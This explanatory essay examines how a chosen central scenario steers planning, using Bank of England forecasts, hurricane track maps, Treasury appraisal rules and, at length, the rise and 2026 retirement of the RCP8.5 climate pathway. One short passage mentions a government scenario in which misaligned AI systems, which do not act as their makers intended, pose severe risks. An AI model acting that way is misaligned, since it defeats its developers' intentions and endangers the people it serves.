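# How the choice of central scenario steers what planners prepare for

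## What a central scenario is and why it matters which one is chosen

Scenario planning means preparing for the future by describing several ways it might unfold, instead of predicting one. Governments, armies, central banks, oil companies and climate scientists all do it. Nobody can prepare for every future, so planners select a handful, and in most exercises one becomes the main case, or central scenario. Planners base the budget on it, refer to it as "the plan", and compare the other futures with it. They may have chosen it because they thought it the most likely future, but often they had some other reason, and sometimes it becomes central without anyone choosing it.

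### The terms

A *forecast* is a statement of what someone expects to happen, ideally with a probability. For a couple planning a garden wedding, it might be a 30% chance of rain on Saturday afternoon. A *scenario* is a coherent description of how things might unfold, without a claim that they will. In one scenario for the wedding, rain starts at noon, the caterers' van gets stuck in the lane and eighty guests crowd into a marquee for sixty. This scenario is useful to the couple whether or not they think it likely. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, makes the same distinction. IPCC (2023) describes scenarios as based on a consistent set of assumptions about forces such as technology and prices, and says they are neither predictions nor forecasts.

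A *baseline*, or business as usual, is the future that planners assume if nobody takes new action. They need one to measure what an action would achieve. For the couple, it might be that the lawn floods again because nobody has dug a drain. IPCC (2014) describes baseline scenarios as counterfactual constructions and warns against taking them for predictions. People easily make that mistake because charts show the baseline as the line from which the others depart, which makes it look like what the experts expect.

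The couple's *central scenario* for their wedding is a dry afternoon with the tables on the grass. Their *tail scenario*, one of low or disputed probability and very large consequences, is a gale that brings the marquee down on the guests. The bride's father thinks a gale in June is *plausible*, meaning likely enough to deserve attention. The groom disagrees, and neither has said how likely a gale would have to be to count as plausible. Professionals leave this threshold unstated too. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, distinguishes possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures and offers five plausible ones, but estimating how likely each one is falls outside its scope.

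Readers can treat a scenario as central just because it is the middle one. In the April issue of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), the Bank's rate-setters published three scenarios, A, B and C, for an economy facing an energy shock from conflict in the Middle East, and left out their usual central forecast. A review by the former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke had already recommended that the Bank use scenarios more and emphasise the central forecast less (Aikman and Barwell, 2026). Taylor (2026), a member of the rate-setting committee, doubts that readers can do without a central scenario. *Central reservations* passes on a warning from the economist Charles Goodhart that people shown an odd number of scenarios tend to take the middle one as central. Taylor also calculated the path that the Bank's traditional method would have given in April, which ran between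 A, the mildest scenario, and B, the middle one. Anyone who read B as the Bank's expectation was therefore assuming a more persistent energy shock than market prices implied.

### How a main case shapes preparation

Hurricane Charley, which struck Florida in August 2004, suggests how strongly one line on a chart can steer people. The US National Hurricane Center's map showed the storm's expected track as a thin black line inside a white cone, which contains the actual path of a storm's centre about two times in three. For some thirty hours, until the afternoon of landfall, the line ran over Tampa Bay. The storm came ashore about 70 miles to the south, at Punta Gorda, with winds of 145 miles an hour. That stretch of coast had been inside the cone for four days. *Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007) reports a later survey in which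 53% of people in one class of risk zone around Tampa Bay had evacuated, against 31% in similar zones on the south-west coast. Roughly half of those who stayed in the south-west said they would have left had the storm appeared to be heading straight for them. The paper does not claim that the black line caused the difference. Official orders, housing, transport and past experience of storms also matter.

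Organisations reach the same result by more elaborate means, most directly through the budget. Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British manual for judging public spending proposals, officials should at least give a central estimate of each cost and benefit, defined as its most likely value, with a range around it. They take their assumptions about general inflation from the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official fiscal forecaster, so business cases for everything from roads to clinics use the same inflation forecast. The ranges may stay close to the central estimate. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works through an invented project with a net benefit of £582,000 on the central estimate. Its "bad" scenario raises equipment costs by 20% and its "worst" scenario by 40%, which still leaves a net benefit of £432,000. This is only a teaching example,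 but both alternatives raise just one number in the central case, and the project doesn't fail in either.

Since 2002 the Pentagon has had a system of common scenarios from which the US armed services work out what forces they need and draw up their spending plans. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the system in *Defense Strategy* (2019). It found that the services' analysis did not depart much from the forces they already planned to have, and did not test key assumptions. Officials told the auditors that they seldom assign their limited number of analysts to alternatives unless senior leaders order it. According to Inside Defense's *Pentagon calls for 'urgent change,' but lacks strategic analysis process*, GAO also found that the services feared bolder options might "jeopardize their forces". These findings do not show what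 the services would have bought otherwise, but they do show an incentive to stay with the main case, because studying alternatives takes staff time and the conclusions may cost a service money.

The central scenario also determines what counts as a surprise. The Bank of England builds each forecast on the previous one by adding "news", meaning new data and changed assumptions since the last round. In February 2026 it expected inflation of 2.0% in April. The actual figure was 2.8%, which would not have been news if the Bank had forecast it. Taylor attributes almost the whole gap to energy.

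Futures that nobody has written down pose a different problem. Planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable", as the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling wrote in his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of the attack on Pearl Harbor (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). A contingency they have never examined seems odd to them, so they assume it is unlikely and see no need to examine it.

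A central scenario is useful because people who have to work together need a common picture. The Government Office for Science wants its five AI scenarios to serve as a "shared baseline" across departments, so that long-term plans fit together. Taylor similarly argues that households and firms need a central forecast against which to interpret news, and that if a central bank doesn't offer one, markets and commentators will. Taylor adds that every scenario is a departure from some central case, so a bank that stops publishing its central forecast still has one in its models. I find no good answer to this in the arguments for using scenarios alone, but Taylor also acknowledges that an error in the central case spreads to every scenario built from it.

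Dangers outside the main scenarios tend to have no one responsible for planning for them. In 2021, a House of Lords committee described how the British government assigns responsibility for dangers through its National Security Risk Assessment, a classified list that held about 130 risks in 2019. For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst case, which is the worst version they still judge plausible. They score its impact and its likelihood over the next two years, and a lead department then takes on the planning. A danger missing from the list has no lead department. If a listed danger turns out worse than its reasonable worst case, it nominally has a lead department, but that department has no scenario for judging how much to prepare.

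### Most likely, worth studying, worth preparing for

Arguments about scenarios often mix three questions: which future is most likely, which is worth studying, and which is worth preparing for. How likely a future is depends on evidence about the world. The value of studying it depends on what planners would learn by working it through, which can be a great deal even if that future never arrives. Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at the oil company Shell in the 1970s, included a "surprise-free" scenario in an early set. Wack (1985) wrote in *Scenarios* that such a future rarely comes to pass, but that managers would reject the whole set unless they recognised their own outlook somewhere in it.

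Whether to prepare for an event also depends on the size of the loss, the cost of acting, and how much the action would help. Most households will have no fire this year, but a smoke alarm is still worth the few pounds it costs. A giant comet arriving with a few weeks' notice might be worth an astronomer's study, but a household could do nothing useful to prepare for it.

The most common mistake is to conclude that a future needs no preparation because it is not the most likely one. Wack saw that this is tempting because forecasts are right more often than not, since the world often stays much as it was. He also saw that they fail at the major shifts, when people need them most. The opposite mistake happens when researchers choose an extreme scenario because it shows an effect clearly, and other people then quote it as a prediction.

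### Three futures and two plans

Suppose a regional water authority considers three futures for the coming year.

| Future | Probability | Loss | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary winter | 90% | £10m | £9m |
| Severe flood | 9% | £100m | £9m |
| Dam failure | 1% | £5,000m | £50m |

Each contribution is the probability multiplied by the loss, and the contributions add up to an expected loss of £68m. The most likely loss, the median and the P90 value are all £10m. The P90 is the figure that nine outcomes in ten do not exceed, and officials often use it as a cautious upper estimate. HM Treasury warns that P90 values often miss tail risks, and here losses above the P90 account for about 87% of the expected loss.

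The authority is considering two plans. Plan A costs £2m and halves the loss from an ordinary winter, perhaps by clearing drains. Plan B costs £10m and halves the loss from a dam failure. In the central scenario, Plan A saves £5m, a net gain of £3m, while Plan B saves nothing and loses its £10m cost. An official who looked only at the central scenario would quickly reject Plan B.

Across all three futures, Plan A has a 90% chance of saving £5m, so its expected saving is £4.5m, or £2.5m after costs. Plan B has a 1% chance of saving £2,500m, so its expected saving is £25m, or £15m after costs. An authority with £12m to spend should do both. With only £10m, it should choose Plan B.

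How likely must a dam failure be for Plan B to pay? Its £10m cost divided by the £2,500m it would save gives 0.4%, or one chance in 250. HM Treasury calls such a figure a switching value, the point at which an option stops being worth the money, and tells officials to calculate switching values for the option they prefer. (To beat Plan A, and not merely pay for itself, Plan B needs a probability of about 0.5%.)

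An argument over whether a dam failure is "plausible" is really about whether its probability exceeds 0.4%. Two engineers who estimate it at 0.6% and 2% should both support Plan B, even though their estimates differ by more than a factor of three. If they estimated 0.3% and 0.5%, only the second should support it. On the British risk assessment's likelihood scale, where each point means a tenfold change, estimates of 0.2% and 1% could receive the same score despite falling on opposite sides of the threshold. The threshold also depends on the plan. A warning system that cost £1m and halved the same loss would be worth its cost at 0.04%, so the same probability of dam failure can justify one measure but not another.

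The arithmetic requires known probabilities, which planners don't have for most catastrophes. HM Treasury itself calls estimating probabilities challenging and subjective. A break-even figure makes the task easier, because planners need only judge whether the probability is above or below 0.4%. Where informed people disagree about that, planners need other rules, such as choosing the plan they would regret least.

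### Planners who faced the choice

Few planners have set out the choice of a central scenario as a calculation. Climate researchers came to use RCP8.5, a pathway of very high emissions, as a reference case, then argued for years over whether it was plausible. Shell's managers had a planning system suited to a world of "more of the same" until Wack's team showed them other possible futures before the 1973 oil crisis. Israeli and American intelligence services tried assigning some of their own analysts to challenge the prevailing view. Britain prepared for pandemic influenza but not for coronaviruses, which seemed the lower risk, according to Hilton's *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, which draws on twelve interviews with civil servants.

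Planning for advanced AI is the newest case, and its planners have little history from which to estimate probabilities. In the last of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios, AI progress takes off and misaligned systems, which do not act as their makers intended, pose severe risks. Forecasters outside government have published their own scenarios, and the companies that build advanced AI have to decide which catastrophes to prepare for.

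## How RCP8.5 became the reference case of climate research

In 2007 a group of researchers picked RCP8.5 as the highest of four pathways for greenhouse gases, and they attached no probability to it. Within about a decade, many other researchers and some governments were comparing all other futures with it, although nobody in climate research had formally chosen it as the central scenario. People with different jobs took the steps in between, and most of those steps were sensible.

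### From coal to watts

*The next generation of scenarios for climate change research and assessment*, by Moss, Edmonds and colleagues, defines an emissions scenario as a description of the greenhouse gases and other climate-altering substances that people might release in future. Scenario writers feed assumptions about population, income, technology and policy into an integrated assessment model, a computer model that links the economy, energy use and farming to a simplified climate. The model calculates how many tonnes of carbon dioxide, methane and other gases the world would emit up to 2100 under those assumptions.

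Climate modellers work from radiative forcing, the change in the balance between the energy that reaches the Earth and the energy that leaves it, measured in watts per square metre (W/m²). Greenhouse gases hold back outgoing heat, so the forcing rises as they build up. RCP8.5 is a Representative Concentration Pathway in which the forcing in 2100 is 8.5 W/m² compared with pre-industrial times, roughly the power of one LED bulb for every square metre of the planet.

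Very different societies can produce the same forcing. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, quotes the modeller Detlef van Vuuren, lead author of the paper that introduced the RCPs, on two routes to 8.5 W/m². One is a crowded world that burns a lot of coal, and the other is a fast-growing rich world that relies on fossil fuels.

A climate model calculates temperatures and rainfall from the forcing, and other researchers use those results to study harvests, floods or disease. The most detailed models need so much computing time that modelling groups can run only a few pathways, so these researchers all work with the same few that were chosen.

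### Scenarios without odds

In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC used one business-as-usual scenario and three with climate policies. By the late 1990s it needed new scenarios, and the people involved disagreed about whether to tell readers how likely each one was. Pielke and Ritchie, two prominent critics of RCP8.5, set out both sides in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (2021) and think both had good arguments.

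The climate scientist Stephen Schneider wanted scenarios to come with probabilities. He argued that policy analysts could not judge how serious a projected impact was without them, and would have to work out implicit ones themselves if the experts gave none. Other scenario authors replied that nobody can assess how likely a particular society is a century ahead, and that a number would mislead people into thinking somebody could.

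Schneider's opponents won, and the IPCC's Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (2000) gave no likelihoods. It stated that a single business-as-usual scenario was "neither desirable nor possible", and it highlighted four scenarios so that climate modellers would not take a middle one for the most likely. None of the scenarios assumed any climate policy. Some environmental groups disliked the result because readers could conclude that emissions might fall modestly by themselves, which weakened the case for acting.

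The two arguments are compatible. The scenario developers argued that the evidence could not support a probability for each scenario, and Schneider argued that readers would supply one anyway. They may well both be right. The developers could have said roughly whether each scenario was high, ordinary or low compared with the others, without giving percentages. The next generation of scenario developers did publish something like that, but it did not reach the people who used the scenarios.

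### Four pathways out of 324

By the mid-2000s the scenarios from 2000 were becoming dated. The IPCC planned its fifth assessment report for 2013, and according to Hausfather climate modellers needed new inputs by 2010. Under the old sequence, climate modellers would have had to wait for the socioeconomic work, and impact researchers would have had to wait for the climate modellers. Moss and colleagues describe a "parallel process" to avoid these delays. Climate modellers would begin at once with a few forcing pathways from the existing literature, while other researchers worked out which kinds of society could produce those pathways.

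The IPCC requested new scenarios but decided not to develop them itself. In September 2007 it convened an expert meeting at Noordwijkerhout in the Netherlands, where participants reviewed options for "benchmark scenarios", the term the IPCC used in its report of the meeting.

*The representative concentration pathways* (van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues, 2011) sets out the rules for choosing the pathways. Each had to rest on a published scenario, and the set had to span the whole range in the literature, from about 2.5 W/m² to 8 or 9 W/m² and beyond. The organisers wanted few pathways, to save computing time, and an even number, to avoid a clear middle one. They also wanted neighbouring pathways to be about 2 W/m² apart, so that climate models would give distinguishable results. They considered 324 scenarios and found 37, from seven modelling teams, that met the criteria. From these they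 chose four, with forcing levels of 2.6, 4.5, 6 and 8.5 W/m², each from a different team's model.

An even number does remove the middle scenario. It doesn't stop people from treating one of the ends as central.

RCP8.5 lay near the 90th percentile of the scenarios without climate policy published at the time, meaning that roughly nine in ten had a lower forcing. About 40 published scenarios reached a similar forcing, but most no-policy scenarios ended the century with emissions closer to those of RCP6. The percentile does not mean that the world had a 10% chance of exceeding RCP8.5, because modellers don't choose scenarios at random. They may well publish several versions of an extreme case that interests them and no moderate ones.

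Van Vuuren and colleagues also required each pathway to be plausible. They considered this requirement met because the scenarios came from published models, which meant at a minimum that the assumptions did not contradict each other and that experts had judged the story plausible. Pielke and Ritchie object that the selection included no check on the social and economic assumptions behind the forcings.

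One reason for including such a high pathway was technical. The climate varies from year to year even without changes in greenhouse gases, and climate models reproduce this variation. If a region's average temperature varies by half a degree from one decade to the next, a warming of 4°C is easy to detect, while a warming of 1°C takes many more model runs to measure. Modellers call the size of the warming relative to the natural variation the signal-to-noise ratio, and Pielke and Ritchie quote the scenario developers on the "good signal-to-noise ratio" that the gap between 2.6 and 8.5 W/m² would give. They add continuity as a second reason: earlier IPCC scenarios had gone about as high, so modellers could compare new results with old.

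*RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) is based on one of the storylines published in 2000. In this scenario, the population reaches 12 billion by 2100, incomes grow slowly, and countries trade little energy or technology. Conventional oil and gas become scarce while renewables improve only slowly, so people turn to coal and use almost ten times as much by the end of the century. The energy needed per dollar of output falls by 0.5% a year, about half the historical rate. Total greenhouse gas emissions triple.

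### "Business as usual"

In their conclusions, Keywan Riahi and colleagues called RCP8.5 "a high-emission business as usual scenario". Energy modellers would find the phrase unremarkable, because the literature held many baselines without climate policy and RCP8.5 was one of the high ones. Other people dropped "high-emission" and called RCP8.5 "the" business as usual scenario. Riahi later told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer in that paragraph. Van Vuuren said RCP8.5 was never meant to be business as usual.

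The design of the four pathways made it easy to mistake RCP8.5 for business as usual. Only RCP8.5 came from a model run without climate policy. Van Vuuren and colleagues thought RCP6 could be treated as a medium baseline, but the run behind it included policy. A crop scientist who wanted to show what would happen without climate action therefore had only one ready-made set of climate data. The socioeconomic scenarios that would have offered a choice of baselines came out in 2017, about five years late. By then, Hausfather writes, hundreds of papers had called RCP8.5 business as usual. Pielke and Ritchie put more of the blame on the IPCC, which they say also used that label, against its own guidance.

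The scenarios' names probably also helped make RCP8.5 the reference case. The labels 2.6, 4.5, 6 and 8.5 make the scenarios look like a single series, although they came from four models with four sets of assumptions. Pielke (2026), in *How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios*, counts the shared naming scheme among the causes and says the outcome can be explained without assuming bad faith. He quotes one participant in the process on how the RCPs could "start a life of their own".

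The label implied that the world would probably end up at 8.5 W/m² unless governments acted, which nobody involved in the selection had claimed. It also implied that the gap between RCP8.5 and a lower pathway measured what climate policy would achieve. Moss and colleagues had warned against interpreting the gap this way, because RCP8.5 also differs from the other three pathways in its population, economy and technology. Policy therefore accounts for only part of the gap.

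The size of the error depends on where the world would have ended up without climate policy. Compared with RCP8.5, a policy that brings the world to RCP4.5 avoids 4 W/m² of radiative forcing. A mid-range 2017 scenario without climate policy reached about 6.5 W/m². Compared with that scenario, the same policy avoids about 2 W/m², even though the world with the policy in place is the same.

In 2022, eleven years after Riahi's paper, the IPCC wrote that high-end scenarios are not typically business-as-usual projections and "should therefore not be presented as such". The passage appears in Climate Matters' *RCP-8.5*, an article on a University of Hamburg blog.

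### Two counts of attention

Pielke and Ritchie searched Google Scholar for papers published between the start of 2020 and mid-June 2021. They found almost 7,200 that used RCP8.5 and nearly 1,500 that used its successor, SSP5-8.5, which kept the same forcing. A little over 8,500 papers used at least one of the two scenarios, so some must have used both.

The method is crude because a term search can't easily separate studies built on RCP8.5 from those that mention it in passing or criticize it. The totals also vary with the search. The 2021 count works out at 13 or 14 papers a day, while Pielke's later article gives roughly 20 a day for early 2020. These counts are better evidence that researchers produced thousands of such papers a year than of any exact figure.

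According to Pielke, RCP8.5 accounted for about a third of all mentions of RCPs in the IPCC's fifth assessment report and nearly 60% in its special report on the oceans and ice. An even split among the four pathways would give each a quarter, so the emphasis on RCP8.5 was modest in the fifth report and heavy in the later one.

In *Betting on the best case* (2021), Jehn, Schneider and colleagues counted something else and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They used a program to count every temperature written in the form "3 °C" in six IPCC reports from 2013 to 2019. They compared the counts with the probability of each level of warming at a given concentration of carbon dioxide, taken from a 2015 book by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman. Their main comparison was for 700 parts per million (ppm), a level many scenarios pass by 2100. The air held a little over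 410 ppm at the time.

| Warming | Probability at 700 ppm | Share of temperature mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C or more | about two-thirds | just over 10% |
| 6°C or more | 10% | under 1% |

More than half of all mentions were of 1.5°C, partly because one of the six reports was a special report on 1.5°C, which governments had requested in the UN climate talks. When Jehn and colleagues left it out, the share fell but remained well above the probability of 1.5°C. The mismatch was smaller at lower concentrations, but mentions and probabilities roughly matched only at about 450 ppm, or at 550 ppm without the special report. According to Jehn and colleagues, the policies that governments had already announced would lead to 550 ppm, so the choice of 700 ppm makes the neglect of higher warming look larger.

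Jehn and colleagues checked every mention of temperatures from 5°C to 10°C by hand and found that many did not refer to global warming in this century. The share that referred to a change in the global average was highest for 7°C, at 57%, and was zero for 10°C. One report mentioned 8°C three times, including once for local warming in the Arctic and once for the water temperature that suits salmon. So the reports contained even less about extreme warming than the raw count suggests.

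A critic objected in an online discussion that the team had searched for the wrong words, because most research on the effects of climate change uses RCP8.5 in 2100, which means warming of a little over 4°C. A search for scenario names would have shown this. The critic listed projections under RCP8.5 from the IPCC's chapters on impacts, covering sea level, crop yields, floods, species loss and fire, but accepted that warming above 5°C gets little study. Others pointed out that the probabilities dated from before the Paris Agreement of 2015 and so gave too much weight to extreme warming.

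The researchers conceded that they had not known how much impact research relied on that one comparison, but they stood by their conclusion for two reasons. First, they had looked at whole IPCC reports, including the parts on the physical climate and on cutting emissions. Second, a single emissions scenario covers a wide range of possible temperatures, so the choice of temperatures to study matters.

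In 2022 Jehn's team extended the count to every IPCC assessment since the first. The early reports gave roughly equal space to warming above and below 2°C. From the fifth report onwards, lower warming got more space, and in the sixth only 14% of mentions were of more than 2°C. Excluding the special report on 1.5°C only lowered the share of 1.5°C in the sixth assessment from 49% to 45%. The team also ran the critic's search and found that mentions of RCP8.5 rose by about 10% between the fifth and sixth assessments, while RCP6 was the scenario mentioned less.

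The critic replied that this proved the point, since research had stayed on RCP8.5 while the IPCC talked more about the Paris targets of 1.5 and 2°C. One commenter proposed counting how many mentions of low temperatures appear next to phrases such as "Paris Agreement" or "policy targets". This would be a good test, because repeating a target is not evidence that anyone studied a world in which governments meet it.

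Both counts can be right. A wheat study that compares RCP2.6 with RCP8.5 adds one to the tally of RCP8.5 papers even if it never mentions 4°C, while a single paragraph on the Paris targets may mention 1.5°C six times. Together, the counts suggest that research concentrated on the extreme pathway, because it gave climate modellers a clear signal, and on the policy targets, because governments had asked about them, with less work on the warming in between. Jehn has since placed this gap at roughly 2 to 3.5°C. That range includes the 2.5 to 2.9°C that the Climate Action Tracker, a group that monitors national climate pledges, expected in 2021 if governments carried out the policies they already had. If so, the warming that looked most likely fell in the less-studied range.

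How much the choice of scenario matters depends on how damage grows with temperature. If damage rises linearly, researchers can estimate the effects at 3°C from those at 2°C and 4°C. They can also use the part of an RCP8.5 model run where warming passes through 3°C. But if an ice sheet or a crop has a threshold at 2.7°C, studies at 2°C and 4°C will show that a change occurred between them but not at what temperature.

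### Outside the journals

The most direct example of a government using RCP8.5 as a reference case is the Fourth National Climate Assessment of 2018, the US government's main report on how climate change affects the country. More than half of its references to RCPs were to RCP8.5. According to Pielke, it used RCP8.5 as the reference future and RCP4.5 as the future in which policy succeeds. Moss and colleagues had warned against subtracting one RCP from another in this way. The assessment also said that emissions were tracking RCP8.5. Glen Peters, research director at the climate institute CICERO in Norway, told Hausfather that this means little, because modellers start all the scenarios from the same base year, so all of them look on track at first.

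Pielke and Ritchie report that the US government also used IPCC scenarios to derive the social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Federal agencies can use this estimate to count the benefit of lower emissions when they judge whether a rule is worth its cost. If damage rises faster than temperature, as many economists assume, a baseline that is too hot makes each extra tonne look more harmful and rules that cut emissions look more valuable. Pielke and Ritchie don't say by how much, and they refer to IPCC scenarios in general, so this is weaker evidence about RCP8.5 itself than the national assessment is.

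Banks and insurers encountered the scenarios through their regulators. Pielke writes that financial regulators in Europe, Britain and the United States require climate stress tests that build on this research. A stress test is meant to show whether a bank would survive a bad case, so a very high emissions pathway is appropriate. Using one does harm if a lender treats the result as the expected loss and prices mortgages on it, and labelling the scenario "business as usual" encourages that mistake. Neither Pielke nor Ritchie names a bank that has done this.

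Pielke makes the same complaint on behalf of engineers who design flood barriers, for whom an implausible scenario is "worse than useless" because it misdirects money. The complaint is fair when an engineer has to decide whether to pay for another metre of wall, but it goes too far when the engineer only wants to know how the barrier would fail in an extreme case. Deciding on the extra metre requires comparing the chance of the extreme flood with a break-even probability, but RCP8.5 came with no probability, and its name made it sound likely.

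## The dispute over whether RCP8.5 was plausible, and its retirement in 2026

People argued about RCP8.5 for years, even though its developers never called it the most likely future and few of its later defenders did. They disagreed about whether the world could follow such a pathway, and whether climate modellers should use it even if the world could not.

### Could anyone burn that much coal?

RCP8.5 requires an enormous amount of coal. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017), in *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal*, traced energy modellers' expectation of such heavy coal use to supply estimates that, since the 1970s, had started from geological totals. Those totals include seams that no company could mine at a profit, so coal looked almost unlimited in the models and became the "backstop", the fuel the world returns to once oil and gas run short. After allowing for this bias, Ritchie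 and Dowlatabadi judged RCP8.5 "exceptionally unlikely". They wanted researchers to stop prioritising its successor, SSP5-8.5, and policy analysts to stop using it as a benchmark.

In *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question*, the same two researchers compared the models with the history of mining. In a simple economic model, higher prices and better machinery make poorer seams worth digging, so recoverable reserves should grow. Over three decades, mining technology improved a great deal and coal output and prices both doubled, but estimated recoverable reserves fell by two-thirds.

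Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, relied more on recent events. Clean energy was getting cheaper and coal use had levelled off, so the pathway became harder to believe each year. They asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, and they put rough likelihood labels on the main scenarios. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), a regional climate service in British Columbia, reproduced the labels for its users, with SSP5-8.5 marked "highly unlikely". This was close to the guidance that Stephen Schneider had wanted from scenario writers in the 1990s.

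In an article for the American Enterprise Institute, *Climate science is about to make a huge mistake*, Pielke argues that a scenario is only as plausible as its assumptions, so if the coal use it assumes is impossible, the scenario is too. Gavin Schmidt, who directs NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, disagrees. In *Scenarios, schmenarios* (2026), he points out that a climate model responds only to the emissions, regardless of the assumptions behind them. Burning less coal could lead to similar warming if forests and oceans absorbed less carbon dioxide than expected, or if the climate turned out to be more sensitive.

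"RCP8.5" can refer to a storyline about coal use or to a level of radiative forcing. The evidence about coal counts strongly against the storyline but less strongly against the forcing level, which the world could reach by other routes or later.

### The defences

In 2020 Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 because it had closely matched actual emissions. Its cumulative emissions were within 1% of the real total, according to *"Worst case" CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*, a summary from their own institute, Woodwell Climate Research Center. They also found it the best match up to the middle of the century under current and stated policies.

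A running total of emissions is slow to show a change in direction. In *Trump's false claims about the IPCC and 'RCP8.5' climate scenario*, McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) report that annual emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s and have since been closer to RCP4.5. Schwalm's argument is reasonable for someone planning a culvert to last until 2045, but the choice of scenario matters less for that planner because the pathways won't have diverged much by then. The argument gives little support for using RCP8.5 to describe 2100.

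Chris Field, who directs an environmental institute at Stanford, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, replied to Pielke and Ritchie in *Climate Scenarios and Reality*, a set of letters in the autumn 2021 *Issues in Science and Technology*. They argued that "business as usual" was an accurate name for a future with heavy fossil fuel use and no climate policy, even if RCP8.5 no longer looked like the most likely high-emissions pathway. They also thought researchers still needed a no-policy future for comparison, and that warnings about it had helped bring about the policies and technologies that made RCP8.5 unlikely.

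Field and McNutt's defence of the name "business as usual" is weak, because RCP8.5 was only one of many possible futures without climate policy, and its emissions were high even among those. The climate scientist Kate Marvel, who defended using RCP8.5 in research on the same letters page, agreed that people should stop calling it business as usual. Field and McNutt's idea that the warning made RCP8.5 less likely by prompting governments to act is more interesting, but hard to test. They offer no evidence that governments would have done less if the same researchers had warned them about 3.5°C of warming.

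The best scientific defence of RCP8.5 is that it is useful even if it is unlikely. Marvel uses it to study what happens as the planet passes a given temperature, and a world that passes 1.5°C on the way to 3°C looks much like one that passes it on the way to something hotter. The IPCC's sixth assessment similarly averaged climate model results at the point where each model reached 2, 3 or 4°C. According to Schmidt, only the SSP5-8.5 runs had enough models reaching 3 and 4°C to do this.

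Schmidt's other example is a finding by ice-sheet modellers that none of their models melted Greenland as fast as the real ice sheet is melting, even under RCP8.5. If the ice in the models responds too slowly, running them with too much warming may give a more realistic result. That is a fair reason to include the high run in a range, but a poor way to obtain a best estimate, since it relies on two errors cancelling.

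The Center for Progressive Reform's *RCP 8.5 Is Fine, Actually* defends the scenario's use in local planning. A global climate model divides the Earth into large cells and can miss what drives extreme heat or rain in one valley. Researchers therefore "downscale" its results, adding local detail through further modelling, but they lack the resources to do this for every combination of scenario and model. If they must choose, a high-emissions run is useful because it shows extremes that might also occur locally under lower emissions. It also serves as a stress test. A bridge that survives RCP8.5 will probably survive anything milder, and if it fails the test, engineers learn how.

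A county would still need a probability to decide how much to spend on strengthening the bridge.

### The decision of April 2026

Climate modelling centres coordinate their experiments through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) so that they all run the same scenarios. CMIP5 used the RCPs and CMIP6 used their successors, the SSPs. Planning for the CMIP7 scenarios began at a meeting in Reading, England, in June 2023. About 80 outside advisers reviewed the drafts, and then the public did. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published the design on 7 April 2026 in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*.

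They wrote that the emissions in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and the recent trend in emissions. Pielke objects to "have become" because he thinks the emissions were implausible from the start.

Van Vuuren and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring", but they set no numerical threshold. They consider a scenario implausible when it is too unlikely to be relevant to the purposes of the exercise, and they acknowledge that this judgement is subjective. The definition is sensible, but it makes plausibility depend on who is using the scenario. A future too unlikely to justify months of supercomputer time may still be likely enough to concern the owner of a nuclear plant.

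Their judgement also rests on the unrealistic assumption, which they acknowledge, that climate change would do no damage to farming, energy use or economic growth. The scenarios leave out this damage because researchers who study it will add it later, and would count it twice if the scenarios already included it. The omission matters most in the hottest scenario, where more than 3°C of warming has no effect on the economy.

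Other researchers have published probabilistic projections of emissions, but van Vuuren and colleagues declined to give probabilities for their scenarios because they think this requires choices on which the field does not agree. They do, however, expect people to judge the High and Very Low scenarios less likely than those in between, because they designed High to have emissions "as high as plausible" and Very Low to have emissions as low as plausible.

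The High scenario describes a world that abandons its existing climate policies. Nationalism and trade barriers spread, residents oppose new wind farms, and scarce materials stop clean energy from getting cheaper. Van Vuuren and colleagues warn against treating it as business as usual or as the no-policy reference for the other scenarios. They also admit that it burns considerably more fossil fuel than the known reserves that companies can extract at today's prices, though well below estimates of total resources, which include undiscovered deposits and those currently too expensive to mine. Pielke, commenting under Schmidt's post, took the fuel use above reserves as a sign that the return to coal had survived in the new set. He has a point, though High emits only about half as much carbon dioxide as its predecessor.

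The Medium scenario keeps policies as they stood in 2025 and ignores promises not yet backed by policy. Van Vuuren and colleagues say that people should not consider it "most likely" either. That warning will be hard to enforce, because Medium reaches 2.9°C and Van Vuuren told McSweeney and colleagues that the world is on course for 2.5 to 3°C. Modelling groups that calculate carbon dioxide concentrations themselves must also, as a top priority, run Medium a second time with the concentrations supplied, to measure the effect of the carbon cycle. Researchers will therefore have more data for Medium than for any other scenario, and plentiful data helped to make RCP8.5 a reference case.

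### The new numbers

Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, compared the final scenarios, released on 1 September, with the old ones. For a fair comparison, he ran both sets through 841 versions of FaIR, a simple climate model. The versions all fit the historical record but differ in how strongly the climate responds.

| Scenario | What it assumes | CO₂ emitted 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Median warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
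|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old) | No climate policy, fossil-fuelled growth | about 7,600 | 4.7°C |
| SSP3-7.0 (old) | No climate policy, regional rivalry | 5,140 | 3.7°C |
| High | Existing policies rolled back | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
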